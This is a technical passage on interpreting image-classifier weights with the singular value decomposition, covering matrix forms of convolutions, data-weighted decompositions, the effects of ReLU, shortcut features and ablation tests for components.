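Training may also affect how interpretable single units are. Bau and colleagues found far fewer interpretable channels in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's responses during training, although its accuracy was slightly higher. They suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its representation away from the channel axes. If so, singular vectors might be more useful in such networks, but the drop in interpretable channels alone doesn't show that they are.

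### Two ways to write a convolution as a matrix

The SVD applies to matrices, but the weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array of *d* filters, each with *c* input channels and *k* × *k* positions. Praggastis and colleagues compare two ways of turning this array into a matrix.

The first way flattens each filter into one row. This gives a matrix W₁ with *d* rows and *ck*² columns. The layer applies each filter to every *k* × *k* patch of its input, so one can also flatten the patches and make them the columns of a second matrix, Ψ(X). The convolution is then an ordinary product:

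Y = W₁ Ψ(X)

Each row of Y is one output channel, and each column is one position. The layer applies W₁ to every patch as a separate feature vector, so W₁ plays the same role as the weight matrix of a dense layer.

The second way flattens the whole input into one long column. The matrix W₂, called the Toeplitz form, then has a separate row for each filter at each position, with the filter's weights in the columns for the inputs it covers there and zeros everywhere else. Both forms produce the same output, but in VGG-16's second convolutional layer, W₁ has 64 rows, one per filter, while W₂ has 64 × 224 × 224, or about 3.2 million.

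A one-dimensional example shows how the choice affects the SVD. Take the filters (1, −1) and (2, 2) and an input with three numbers, so that each filter fits in two positions:

| Form | Rows | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (1, −1), (2, 2) | 2.83, 1.41 |
| W₂ | (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1), (2, 2, 0), (0, 2, 2) | 3.52, 2.24, 1.60 |

The Gram matrix of W₁ has 2 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the two filters are perpendicular. The Gram matrix of W₂ contains this 2×2 matrix twice, once for each position, along with inner products between filters at different positions, such as (1, −1, 0)·(0, 2, 2) = −2. These inner products change the singular values, even though the filters are uncorrelated when applied to the same patch. A longer input would add singular values to W₂ but not to W₁.

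Praggastis and colleagues choose W₁ because its Gram matrix contains exactly the correlations between filters, as in a dense layer. They consider the meaning of the extra entries in W₂ unclear. This is a good reason to use W₁ for studying relations between filters, but W₂ is better suited to other questions, such as how much the layer can stretch a complete input. The maximum stretch is the largest singular value of W₂. In the example, it is larger than the largest singular value of W₁ because neighbouring patches overlap, so the middle number of the input counts twice.

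The SVD of W₁ splits a convolutional layer into three steps. The right singular vectors, folded back into blocks of *c* × *k* × *k* weights, act as a new set of filters. The layer scales their outputs by the singular values, and the left singular vectors then mix the results into the original channels. Each component therefore produces one signal for every patch of an image, rather than one for the whole image. Praggastis and colleagues average these signals over all patches to build their hypergraphs of classes and singular vectors. They acknowledge that a strong response in one small area can disappear in the average.

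### The spectral check

Praggastis and colleagues also compared the two forms using the work of Martin and Mahoney, who fitted power laws to the eigenvalues of dense layers. Other researchers dispute that the tails follow power laws, but the fitted exponent α can still summarise them. If W₁ is the right counterpart of a dense matrix, its eigenvalues should be distributed similarly.

In VGG-16's first convolutional layer, the eigenvalues from W₁ had a heavy tail like those of dense layers, while those from W₂ did not. However, this layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so W₁ has at most 27 nonzero singular values, which is very few for judging the shape of a tail. The exponents for the other 12 convolutional layers are mixed:

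| Layers of VGG-16 | α from W₁ | α from W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 1.66 to 3.9 | 3.42 to 5.05 |
| 7 to 13 | 3.03 to 5.58 | 1.75 to 3.27 |

A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. W₁ has the smaller exponent in layers 2 to 6, but W₂ does in layers 7 to 13. Seven of the 12 exponents for W₁ are also above 3.5, where the usual fitting method becomes unreliable. VGG-16 alone therefore gives no clear reason to prefer W₁.

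The comparison across networks is more favourable. Praggastis and colleagues computed Martin and Mahoney's measure of network quality for ImageNet models of different depths from three families, ResNeXt, FD-MobileNet and MeNet, for which earlier calculations had given mixed results. The measure multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and sums over layers. It predicted test accuracy considerably better with W₁ than with W₂. Using W₁ also worked better than the original method, which split the filters into small separate matrices.

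This supports using W₁ to summarise a convolutional layer's singular values. It doesn't test the singular vectors, which can be completely different in two matrices with the same singular values. The evidence on whether the components correspond to anything recognisable is separate and mostly visual.

### What convolutional components respond to

The simplest example is the small MNIST network whose dense layer produced the S-curve and the figure eight. In its second convolutional layer, ten singular vectors were significant for at least one digit, and they formed four groups. The top group was significant for all ten digits, so it represents something every image contains.

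Two of the other groups differ in how they respond to the black background. The first group contains two vectors that respond to large black regions. One of them responds most strongly where black lies just to the left of a white stroke. The layer amplifies this vector slightly (singular value 1.41) and weakens the other (0.9). The second group has a single vector (singular value 0.88), which responds most strongly to images with more white and only narrow bands of black around the edges. Praggastis and colleagues conclude that this part of the hierarchy separates images partly by how much of them is background.

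That is a plausible way to tell some digits apart, since a 1 usually uses less ink than an 8. But the method may be biased towards such findings, because averaging over all patches turns a detector for blank patches into a measure of how much of the image is blank. A vector that responds to a small but decisive detail, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, would have a low average and might not pass the threshold.

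The second example is the seventh convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Praggastis and colleagues optimised images for groups of singular vectors and observed that those linked to living things had softer edges than those linked to vehicles, which fits the difference between fur or feathers and metal bodywork. But they didn't measure edge softness or compare the images with ones optimised for single channels or random directions, so the difference could come from the layer's features generally rather than from the singular vectors.

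Average filter responses can also separate animals from vehicles, without decomposing the network's weights. Chouman and colleagues computed each CIFAR-10 class's average response in each of the 128 filters of their network's third layer, then compared these averages between classes. The mean cosine similarity was 0.86 between two vehicle classes and 0.85 between two animal classes, but 0.72 between an animal class and a vehicle class. The most similar pair was cat and dog, at 0.97, and the least similar was airplane and frog, at 0.59.

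To see what these cosines imply for an SVD, suppose every pair had exactly the average value for its type. The ten class averages, scaled to length one, would then have these components:

| Pattern of classes | Singular value |
|---|---|
| all ten classes together | 2.84 |
| animals vs. vehicles | 0.89 |
| differences among animals (five components) | 0.39 each |
| differences among vehicles (three components) | 0.37 each |

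The largest component reflects what all classes share, as expected, since responses after a ReLU can't be negative. The contrast between animals and vehicles comes next, well ahead of any finer distinction. The two dense layers that follow can inherit this grouping, so finding the same contrast in an SVD of their weights doesn't mean they created it.

### Decomposing responses instead of weights

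Several methods apply the SVD to a network's responses to a set of images rather than to its weights. Like PCA, they find the directions that are prominent in those responses, whether or not the next layer uses them.

In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) decomposed a network's responses to images. They ran 1% of the ImageNet training images through Inception V3, averaged each channel of a late layer over all positions, and put the averages into a matrix with one column per image. The left singular vectors of this matrix are directions in the space of channels.

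Because a prominent direction may be irrelevant to the prediction, they ranked the directions again for each class. For each image, they multiplied the amount of the direction in the responses by the rate at which the class score changes along it, then averaged over images. If the layer fed directly into the class layer, this rate would be u·wₖ, where u is the direction and wₖ is the row for class *k*. The product would then be

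(u·h)(u·wₖ)

which is the part of the logit that comes from direction u. The second step therefore brings back the information about the weights that the first step left out.

The best directions for four classes highlighted lionfish fins, zebra stripes, the lettering and tyres of police vans, and the reflections on bubbles. In a study, 30 participants saw four image segments for one direction and one for another, and picked the odd one out 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This shows that the directions are coherent, but the study didn't include channels or random directions for comparison.

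Graziani and colleagues compared singular vectors with random neurons and random directions as ways to find unusual training images. The network's accuracy was 90% on the images flagged by the singular vectors and 92% on those flagged by a random neuron or a random direction. The singular vectors were therefore slightly better at finding difficult images, while single neurons had no advantage over random directions. This is only weak evidence, because the gap is two points and has no uncertainty estimate. The comparison also used singular vectors of responses, so it provides little evidence about singular vectors of weights.

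They also tested how important the directions were by hiding the pixels where each one's response was strongest. Hiding the pixels for the top direction reduced performance on about 400 of the 1000 classes, and hiding those for the top five affected 962. Each direction's pixels cover a fifth of the image, so hiding the pixels for five directions can remove much of it and would cause some loss whatever the directions meant.

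Another reason to decompose responses is stability. Avalos, Akagi and Nishiura (2021), in *Visible fingerprint of X-ray images of epoxy resins*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish four types of resin and wanted to show which image structures mattered. The map from the most active channel changed considerably when they restarted training from different weights. The leading left singular vector of all the early channels' maps hardly changed, even with a different architecture. However, all these maps come from the same X-ray image, so what they have in common should depend little on the particular filters, and the stability may reflect the image more than what the network learned.

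### Linking the decompositions of successive layers

All the methods so far examine one layer at a time. Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, connect the components of neighbouring layers in a graph. A component in one layer writes the pattern uᵢ to its outputs, and a component in the next layer reads the direction vⱼ from its inputs. The strength of the link between them is

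(vⱼ·uᵢ)²

which is 1 if the second component reads exactly what the first one writes, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For hidden dense layers, this offers a way around the problem that the outputs have no names: one can follow a component forward, layer by layer, until it reaches the classes.

Some links will look strong by chance. For random directions in *n* dimensions, the average strength is 1/n, and Meller and Berkouk derive the distribution around this average to set a threshold. In a small MNIST network with layers of 40 neurons, they chose a threshold of about 0.05, which 15% of random links would pass. Two layers with 40 components each have 1600 possible links, so about 240 would appear in the graph even without training. The overall pattern is therefore more informative than any single link.

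After training, the components with large singular values formed strong links with each other, while the rest looked randomly connected. Removing the weakly connected components changed accuracy by no more than about one point. Meller and Berkouk then trained networks of different widths on images of clothing. The number of strongly linked components barely changed when they added neurons, as long as the network already had enough neurons. This agrees with evidence from random matrix theory that learning often occupies only a small part of a layer.

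Meller and Berkouk's graph also covers convolutional layers, where they use the same flattened filters as Praggastis and colleagues. The link between two convolutional components is a small filter rather than a single number, so they measure the link's strength by the sum of the filter's squared weights. In VGG networks, they found one dominant connection that runs through several deep layers. They also found that batch normalisation can create strong links between components with singular values near zero.

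The main limitation is that the graph leaves out the ReLU between layers. If we rotate the outputs of one layer and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, every uᵢ and vⱼ rotates in the same way, so all the links stay the same. The network's predictions would also stay the same if there were no ReLU, but with one they would generally change, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The graph can therefore be the same for a network whose features line up with single neurons and one whose features are spread over many, the difference at issue in the dispute over directions.

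## What the decomposition cannot show about a model's reasoning

The SVD describes a dense layer's weight matrix exactly, but a prediction also depends on the features that reach the matrix and, in AlexNet and VGG-16, on the ReLUs between dense layers. An explanation based on the weight matrix alone therefore has several gaps. Most can be at least partly filled, usually by running images through the network.

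### The scale of a feature

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, multiply its outgoing weights by 10, and get the same logits for every image. In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) list other adjustments that don't change a network's predictions, such as scaling the weights that feed a batch normalisation layer.

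If we do this to feature 3 in the original four-class example, the car row becomes (−2, 0, 5) and the truck row (−2, 0, −5):

| Component | Original singular value | After rescaling feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| animals vs. vehicles | 4 | 4 |
| cat vs. dog | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| car vs. truck | 0.71 | 7.07 |

The contrast between car and truck moves from last place to first, although the classifier hasn't changed. In most matrices the left singular vectors would change too, and they stay the same here only because the columns are perpendicular.

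Weight decay limits this freedom, because the penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same sum of squares. But that balance is not directly related to how much a feature matters for the classes.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested a more general change on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the feature vector *h* with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so every prediction stayed the same. On average, however, the cosine similarity between two images' feature vectors changed by 0.05, and each image kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. Cosines between class rows also depend on D. Most such matrices would need an extra linear step after the ReLU, whereas rescaling single features fits into the existing network.

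### Weighting the decomposition by data

Let C be the average of hhᵀ over a set of images, so that each entry is the average product of two features. Instead of W, we can decompose WC^(1/2), where C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. Replacing *h* by Dh turns C into DCDᵀ, and the Gram matrix becomes

(WD⁻¹)(DCDᵀ)(WD⁻¹)ᵀ = WCWᵀ

which no longer contains D. The singular values and left singular vectors depend only on this matrix, so rescaling the features can't change them.

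To check this in the example, suppose every feature has an average square of 1 and no two features are ever nonzero in the same image. Then C is the identity, and the singular values are 4, 1.41 and 0.71 as before. Dividing feature 3 by 10 reduces its average square to 0.01. The weighting then multiplies its enlarged column by √0.01 = 0.1, which restores the original values.

WCWᵀ is also the average of (Wh)(Wh)ᵀ, the table of average products between logits before the biases are added. The neural dependencies between classes come from this table, which one can compute from the logits alone. Component *i* reads from the direction Wᵀuᵢ/sᵢ, a weighted sum of class rows as in the ordinary SVD. These directions need not be perpendicular, but the product of an image's amounts of any two of them averages zero across images.

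Compression methods use the same decomposition because truncating it gives the smallest average squared error in the layer's outputs:

average of ‖(W − Ŵ)h‖² = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^(1/2)‖²

Here Ŵ is the truncated matrix, and the norm on the right is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) predicts the greatest benefit in layers with outlier features and identifies the need to estimate C as the drawback. For ResNet-50, C has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

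The result also depends on the choice of images. A sample without vehicles could remove the car-vs.-truck component, even though the network can still distinguish cars from trucks. The remedy is complete only for a class layer, because its logits have a fixed scale. In a hidden dense layer, we can also multiply a neuron's row by 10 and divide the matching column of the next layer by 10, which changes WCWᵀ.

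### Unused directions and biases

A large singular value has no effect on the logits if the images' feature vectors have no component along the corresponding right singular vector. Suppose no image activates feature 3 in the original example. Adding 100 to the cat row's weight for that feature changes no image's logits, but it raises the largest singular value to just over 100 and makes the first left singular vector point almost entirely toward "cat".

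Adding a matrix A to a layer's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, however large A is, if Ah = 0 for the layer's input h on every image. Hidden ReLU layers have more freedom, because a change to a neuron's incoming weights doesn't matter for images on which the neuron stays inactive. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) measured this freedom in small MNIST networks late in training. In the second and third hidden layers, the weight changes that preserve the outputs on 10,000 training images, as long as the same neurons stay active, made up 16% to 64% of the dimensions of the weights. Much of such a weight matrix could therefore be different without affecting the network's outputs on those images.

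The data-weighted SVD removes unused directions because C^(1/2) multiplies them by zero. It can still rank a feature highly when that feature has the same large value in every image. Subtracting the average feature vector before computing C corrects this and keeps the result independent of scale.

An experiment on transformers shows how much usage can matter. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained an auxiliary network that approximates part of each transformer layer with sparse "concept" features. This network's weights give the strength of the link between any two concepts. For 50 ImageNet classes, they selected the ten concepts with the strongest links, replaced those concepts' activations with the average, and measured accuracy. They compared this selection method with selecting concepts by how often they are active together, and by the product of the two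 measures.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | Random concepts (%) | Selected by weights (%) | Selected by co-activation (%) | Selected by product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 66 | 48 | 50 | 22 |
| DINO | 76 | 73 | 67 | 72 | 62 |
| supervised transformer | 70 | 66 | 60 | 62 | 44 |

The concepts found using the weights alone mattered, but those found using the product were more important in all three models. These concepts aren't singular vectors, but an analysis of singular vectors that uses only W also leaves out the information that the product adds.

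W also omits the biases. For the image with h = (1, 0.5, 0), the logits for cat and dog are 2.5 and 1.5. A bias of 2 for "dog" would reverse the prediction without changing the decomposition. One can append the biases to W as an extra column and a 1 to every feature vector, as Lanzillotta and Hofmann do. But appending a 10 instead and dividing the column by 10 gives the same logits and different singular values. *Singular Values for ReLU Layers* (Dittmer, King and Maass, 2018) rejects the approach because there is no unique way to do it. Weighting by data solves this problem too, since the choice of constant only rescales one feature.

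### Concepts that overlap

Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, even when the patterns a network learns are not. Suppose a hidden dense layer has a neuron for stripes with weights (1, 0) and one for hooves with weights (−0.6, 0.8). The SVD splits this layer into one component for stripes as opposed to hooves (singular value 1.26) and another for stripes and hooves together (singular value 0.63).

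For an image with h = (0, 1), the stripes neuron gets 0 and the hooves neuron gets 0.8. The first component contributes (−0.4, 0.4) and the second (0.4, 0.4). The sum is correct, but the SVD represents an image that involves only hooves as two equally large contributions that cancel for stripes.

A layer can also respond to more patterns than it has components. If three neurons read from directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, their weight matrix has only two components with nonzero singular values. Networks may store many features in overlapping directions like this, which researchers call superposition.

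Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a decomposition without these restrictions. It divides the parameters of a whole network into parts that should meet three conditions:

- The parts add up to the original parameters.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each part is simple, which means that it has low rank and involves few layers.

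The SVD of a single matrix meets the first condition exactly, and its components have rank one. But it does not favour using few components per image. In the example, splitting the layer into its two rows would use fewer components for the image with h = (0, 1), which needs only the hooves row.

The original method was computationally demanding because every part was as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead divides each matrix into rank-one parts, and allows more parts than the matrix's rank. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict the importance *g* of every part on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1 and trains the parts so that the network's output stays the same. It must therefore be possible to remove a part with *g* = 0, wholly or partly and in combination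 with others, without affecting the output. A penalty keeps *g* low. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) chose the removals adversarially, to do as much damage as possible. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found many parts that were easy to interpret. They compare the method to an SVD that allows extra components and takes later nonlinearities into account.

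None of the three papers decomposes an image classifier. Their decompositions depend on how strongly one enforces each competing condition, whereas the SVD of a given matrix is fixed except for the signs of the singular vectors and the choice of vectors when singular values are equal. One also has to assume that a realistic network has distinct mechanisms to find, a requirement acknowledged in the 2026 paper.

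### ReLU between dense layers

Without ReLUs and biases, VGG-16's first two dense layers would be equivalent to the single matrix W₂W₁. With ReLU, Dittmer and colleagues write the output of the first layer as

ReLU(W₁h) = Dₕ U S Vᵀ h

where Dₕ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active for this image and a 0 for each inactive one. The two layers together therefore apply the matrix W₂DₕW₁, which can differ from image to image.

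This affects even a single layer. For an image with h = (1, 0), the layer with neurons for stripes and hooves gives:

| Component | Before ReLU (stripes, hooves) | After ReLU (stripes, hooves) |
|---|---|---|
| stripes vs. hooves, alone | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| stripes and hooves, alone | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| both together | (1, −0.6) | (1, 0) |

After ReLU, the components' separate results add up to (1, 0.2), which is not what the layer produces. By itself, the second component activates the hooves neuron, but in the full layer the first component keeps that neuron off.

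Dittmer and colleagues extended singular values to layers with ReLU. They approximate the layer with another ReLU layer whose weight matrix has rank at most *k*, and define the corresponding singular value as the largest error the best approximation makes on any input of length up to one. They prove that this value never exceeds the ordinary singular value, because ReLU can't increase the distance between two vectors. A truncation that is accurate before ReLU is therefore at least as accurate after it. They found no straightforward way to extend the singular vectors.

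Praggastis and colleagues rely on this work when they argue that only inputs aligned with the top singular vectors persist past ReLU, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Whether a contribution survives ReLU depends on its signs as well as its size. If an input's only contribution comes from a component with a singular value of 10 and the output pattern (−0.71, −0.71), ReLU removes it completely, whereas a contribution from a component with a singular value of 1 and the pattern (0.71, −0.71) survives in part.

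The idea that only a few directions matter comes from experiments with small networks. Dittmer and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest singular values from a CIFAR-10 network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. After this had reduced the weight matrices to ranks of 18, 8 and 6, the network's accuracy was still about 50%, compared with 52% at the start. But they retrained the network along the way, which could have changed the remaining directions to do what the removed ones had done.

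For a single image, or for images that activate the same neurons, W₂DₕW₁ is an ordinary matrix with an SVD. That SVD correctly describes the two layers' weights for those images, but it doesn't extend to images that activate different neurons.

### A nonlinear singular value theory

Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, apply a decomposition to the whole network instead of one layer. They prove that most common networks, on a bounded set of inputs and measured from a reference image, can be written as

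f(x) = U S v(x)

where x is the image and v(x) is a nonlinear function that replaces the product Vᵀh. This function has the same length as x and gives different values for different images. The first condition addresses the problem of scale, since nobody can multiply the features by 10 if their length has to match the image's. The largest singular value then limits how strongly the network can amplify an image on its way to the logits.

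One can train a network in this form by rescaling each feature vector to the length of its image and adding a second network that reconstructs the image from the features. On MNIST, such a network reached 97.45% accuracy, compared with 97.55% for a similar one without the rescaling.

Brown and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping every image of one class and progressively fewer of the others. For images of the complete class, the share of the signal along the leading singular direction rose from about 0.1 to about 0.95. The smallest singular values shrank in all three data sets. The leading direction can therefore reflect which class was most common in training. But removing images also made the training sets smaller and the training shorter, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

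The condition on v(x) fixes only lengths, although the paper describes the theory as tying distances between features to distances between images. Two nearly identical images can have feature vectors of almost the same length that point in very different directions. You can also tell little about an image's content from its length in pixel space, since doubling every pixel value doubles the length.

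The theory is less useful for existing classifiers. Brown and colleagues give a procedure that needs only a network's outputs, but its matrix U just reorders the classes. Each component therefore belongs to a single class and cannot show contrasts such as animals versus vehicles.

### Shortcut features

Even a perfect description of the dense layers wouldn't show how earlier layers computed the features. A component that separates huskies from wolves may respond to the shape of the muzzle, or to snow if the training images mostly showed wolves in snow. The class layer could have the same weights in both cases.

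Test accuracy may not reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut or on the genuine feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that models relying too much on shortcuts can be accurate on average but no better than guessing on examples where the shortcut's usual correlation with the label is absent or reversed. In the simplified model the paper analyses, the shortcut competes with the genuine feature during training and eventually suppresses it.

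A direct check is to change the suspected shortcut in an image and leave everything else alone. For component *i*, the effect on the wolf logit relative to the husky logit is

sᵢ vᵢ·(h_snow − h_grass) (uᵢ[wolf] − uᵢ[husky])

Suppose uᵢ is 0.5 for wolf and −0.5 for husky, and a wolf in snow produces a signal of 4. If the signal falls to 1 when we paste the same wolf onto grass, three-quarters of the component's support for "wolf" came from the background. The edited image has to look natural, or the network might respond to traces of the editing.

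ImageNet classifiers rely on shortcuts. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports eucalyptus leaves for "koala", twigs for "indigo bunting" and forest for "mountain bike". It finds them using principal components of a ResNet-50's features. It collects shortcuts for 100 classes, including 46 for which an earlier method had reported none. A decomposition can therefore help to find shortcuts, but someone has to look at images to recognise them.

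Other methods trace concepts through the layers before the classifier. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts and recovered the critical ones, including graffiti for "freight car". Intervening on the shortcut features made the transformer rely less on them, with little loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues look for shortcuts automatically by comparing how strongly two concepts are linked with how often they are active together.

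### Testing a component by removing it

To find out whether a component matters for predictions, one can remove it and compare the damage with that from removing something else. For a class layer, the test could work as follows:

1. Subtract the mean row from W and compute the SVD.
2. For each test image, replace the feature vector's part along vᵢ with its average over a separate set of images. Setting it to zero instead would also shift the average logits, which is a change of bias.
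3. Record how much the loss changes for each class.
4. Repeat this with random directions, scaling each change to the same length as the one along vᵢ.
5. Train the network again from other random starts and check whether similar components damage the same classes.

In ResNet-50, a random direction has on average more than half of its squared length in dimensions that don't affect the probabilities, so almost any component would look important compared with one. A fairer control takes random directions only from the dimensions that do affect the probabilities.

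Measuring each class separately also matters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit tends to have little effect on overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy for some classes. If removing a component lowers accuracy by 40 points for five of 1000 classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. Recording changes too small to alter the predicted class helps too. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, as well as the share of predictions that change.

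Repeating the removal test for many components and training runs takes time, so a quick estimate is useful for choosing which components to test. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) multiplies each singular value of the data-weighted matrix by the rate at which the loss changes with that value. The sign of the product indicates whether removing the component should raise or lower the loss. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant as the singular value falls to zero, so it can't replace actually removing the component.

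There seems to be no published test of this kind on the class layer of an image classifier. The closest is Xu (2026), *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, which studied the final layer of ten language models. That layer has one row per token (a word or part of a word), so it resembles a class layer with a very large number of classes. Xu centred the rows, sorted the singular directions into 20 equal bands, and replaced the features in one band at a time with their average. As a control, he made changes of the same length in random directions.

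Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected from the band's small singular values, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much. The bottom band changed the probabilities more than the random directions did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

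This happens because the distance the logits move counts every pair of tokens equally, while the effect of a small change on the prediction weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities. In the four-class example, cat and dog together have 98% of the probability for the image with h = (1, 0.5, 0), so a change in the difference between their logits has about 3000 times the weight of an equal change for car and truck. Xu found that the bottom band contained an unusually large share of the difference between the logits of the two most likely tokens.

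In all ten models, truncating the SVD by removing the 5%, 10% or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random directions. Ranking the directions by their estimated effect on the predictions instead avoided this at 10% and 20%. Truncating a data-weighted SVD worked even better in most models. Staats and colleagues had already found important components among those with the smallest singular values in the inner layers of language models.

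Image classifiers may differ from language models. A language model usually has many more tokens than features, while ResNet-50 has more features than classes. Complete neural collapse would also make the singular values equal, leaving no bottom band. But classifiers also have to distinguish between a few likely candidates, and a contrast between two similar classes can have a small singular value. ImageNet's many dog breeds, which compete mainly with each other, would be a good place to look for the same effect.
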